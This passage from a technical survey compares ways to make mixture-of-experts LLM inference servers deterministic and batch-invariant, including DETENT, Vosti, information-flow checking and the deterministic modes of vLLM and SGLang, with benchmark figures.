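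It would be simpler to switch freely among kernels that give identical results, but the code doesn't show which ones do. For Qwen3-30B, all 18 settings of the expert kernel gave bitwise identical results, so switching among them changed nothing. For another model, two versions of an attention kernel gave different values for 31 of 32 log-probabilities.

On four H100 GPUs, DETENT increased the typical time per output token by 11% for Qwen3-30B and by 8% to 10% for the dense model Llama-3.1-70B. The Qwen3-30B figure is the best published for a sparse model on current servers, but both results depend on tuning for the right traffic. When Xin and colleagues tuned Qwen3-30B for short chats and then sent it long documents, it took up to 4.17 times as long per token, and the median wait for the first token rose from 0.24 to 4.75 seconds. Retuning takes 10 to 20 minutes, but new settings can change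 the answers, so an operator who wants to reproduce old answers has to keep the old settings.

The tests also provide evidence of how much ordinary batching affects a sparse model's benchmark results, which studies of evaluation have mostly left open. Xin and colleagues ran the 1,319 GSM8K problems on an unmodified SGLang server at three levels of load. For the sparse Qwen3-30B, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, while the score stayed between 93.71% and 94.01%. For the dense Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16. The sparse model was less stable, but it is also smaller and from a different family, so its experts may not be the reason.

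The table sets the remedies side by side.

| Remedy | What it removes | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capacity limit | Competition | Other requests can't take a token's place | Each layer waits for its busiest expert |
| Capacity counted within each request | Competition between requests | A request loses places only to its own tokens | Tokens can still lose places, and prompts need fixed divisions |
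| Separate batches per customer | All influence of other customers' text | Holds for any model, but rounding can still vary | Much lower throughput |
| Expert Threshold routing | Competition under expert choice | Other tokens can't move the cut-off | Uneven loads, and a model that suits it |
| Batch-invariant kernels from Thinking Machines Lab | Rounding differences | Bitwise identical results | 62% more time (Qwen3-8B, one GPU) |
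| *LLM-42* | Rounding differences | Same text for requests that ask for it | 3% longer response with 2% of requests protected (Llama-3.1-8B, H100) |
| MarginGate | Most rounding differences | Same text in tests, but no proof | 29% more time (Llama-3.1-8B, A6000) |
| CoRun | Rounding differences | Same tokens and probabilities on a fixed setup | Long waits for a first token, and wasted work at low load |
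| DETENT | Rounding differences | Bitwise identical results while the settings stay fixed | 11% more time per token (Qwen3-30B, four H100s) |

The first four remedies would not make the arithmetic repeatable, and the five remedies for rounding would not prevent a request from losing its place at a full expert.

### Checking a model for paths between users

Tests can show that a model or server lets requests affect each other, but passing them doesn't prove that this can't happen. Küchler and colleagues, who built the architectural backdoors described earlier, also developed a way to prove that a model prevents requests in the same batch from affecting each other. Their method is a form of information-flow checking, which traces where data can go in a program.

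The checker works on the model's graph, which lists the model's operations and the connections between them. It labels each input with the request it came from and follows the labels through the graph. When an operation combines several values, its result carries all of their labels. The model passes only if each request's output carries that request's label and no other.

For instance, multiplying each request's numbers by the model's weights adds no new labels. Some models find the largest number in the whole batch to set a scale for lower-precision numbers, which mixes all the labels. This batch-wide step caused the leaks the team found on Hugging Face.

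A mixture-of-experts layer with shared capacity should fail this check, because whether one request's token gets a place depends on the other requests. A dropless layer ought to pass, but it is harder to analyse. The software typically regroups all the users' tokens by expert and then restores their order, so a checker has to follow data whose position depends on the text. If it can't, it has to reject a safe model.

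This kind of check would not detect rounding differences. The graph may not specify the order in which an operation adds up a request's numbers, so a model with no path between users can still produce different bits in different batches.

### Proving that a server is deterministic

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) also covers the order of addition. It defines a server as deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and random seed always get bitwise identical logits at every output position that both reach, in any two runs on the same setup. The logits must stay the same even if the batch changes, the server divides the prompt differently, or it reuses stored results in one run but not the other. The definition doesn't require the answer to be right.

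Vosti is a server written so that its developers could prove this property. The proof has two parts:

- The first part concerns the program that schedules requests and manages the cache. It treats each GPU operation as a black box whose result depends only on one request's input, and shows that the program always gives the box the right tokens and stored values. If this holds at one step, it holds at the next, and so for the whole answer.
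- The second part opens the boxes. An automatic analyser reads the source code of the kernels and shows that they perform the same operations on a token, in the same order, whatever the batch looks like.

The proof still relies on unverified assumptions, including that the compiler correctly turns the source code into GPU instructions and that the two parts match. An expert layer with shared capacity cannot satisfy the first part's description of a box, because its result for one request depends on the other requests. An attempt to prove that a server with such a layer is deterministic would therefore correctly fail.

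Vosti also matched in all 5,488 comparisons that Qin and colleagues ran on seven Llama and Gemma models. On an H200 GPU, it generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode or either server's ordinary mode.

### What vLLM and SGLang offer for sparse models

Both of the main open-source servers now have a built-in mode for repeatable answers, called "batch-invariant" in vLLM and "deterministic" in SGLang. LMSYS describes SGLang's mode as building on the work of Thinking Machines Lab. Each mode uses one conservative kernel for each operation, doesn't split attention sums, combines results from several GPUs in a fixed order, and uses a single setting for the expert kernel.

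The modes work with at least some mixture-of-experts models. Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B on four H100 GPUs and changed the other requests in the batch, the request's position, and how much of its prompt was cached. Both modes gave bitwise identical results throughout. Since these servers don't normally make requests compete for experts, turning on the mode and leaving batch-aware routing off should remove both causes of batch dependence for this model.

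The modes are slow, however. Averaged over several kinds of traffic, SGLang's took 2.4 to 2.6 times as long per token as DETENT, and vLLM's took 3.4 to 5.7 times as long. Some of these runs overloaded the slower servers, so the gap would be smaller at a comfortable load. The modes also slow every request in the batch. *LLM-42* reports that when one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's mode cut the output of the whole batch from 931 to 415 tokens per second. LLM-42, CoRun and DETENT are all modifications of these two servers, so they are options mainly for operators willing to maintain research code.

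A mode that works for one model may fail for another. Qin and colleagues tested both modes, each with two attention kernels, on two dense models. When they changed only the batch, all 296 comparisons matched for Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma3-4B, 193 to 256 matched, depending on the server and kernel, compared with 70 and 81 in the ordinary modes, so its outputs still weren't batch-invariant. Qin and colleagues suggest that the mismatches may reflect limits in what the modes cover rather than bugs.

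Random sampling can also make a request's output depend on its batch. SGLang can derive each request's random draws from a seed, which should make sampled answers repeatable. Xin and colleagues found that this worked when every request in the batch sampled the same way. But when another request used greedy decoding or sampled only from the most likely tokens, the output of the request they were testing changed in all 20 tests.

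The number format can also undo the guarantee. Some servers save time by using 8-bit numbers with a scale calculated from the whole batch. One request with unusually large values then changes the scale for every request in the batch, which is the same leak found on Hugging Face through information-flow checking. Xin and colleagues advise using a separate scale for each token or a fixed scale.
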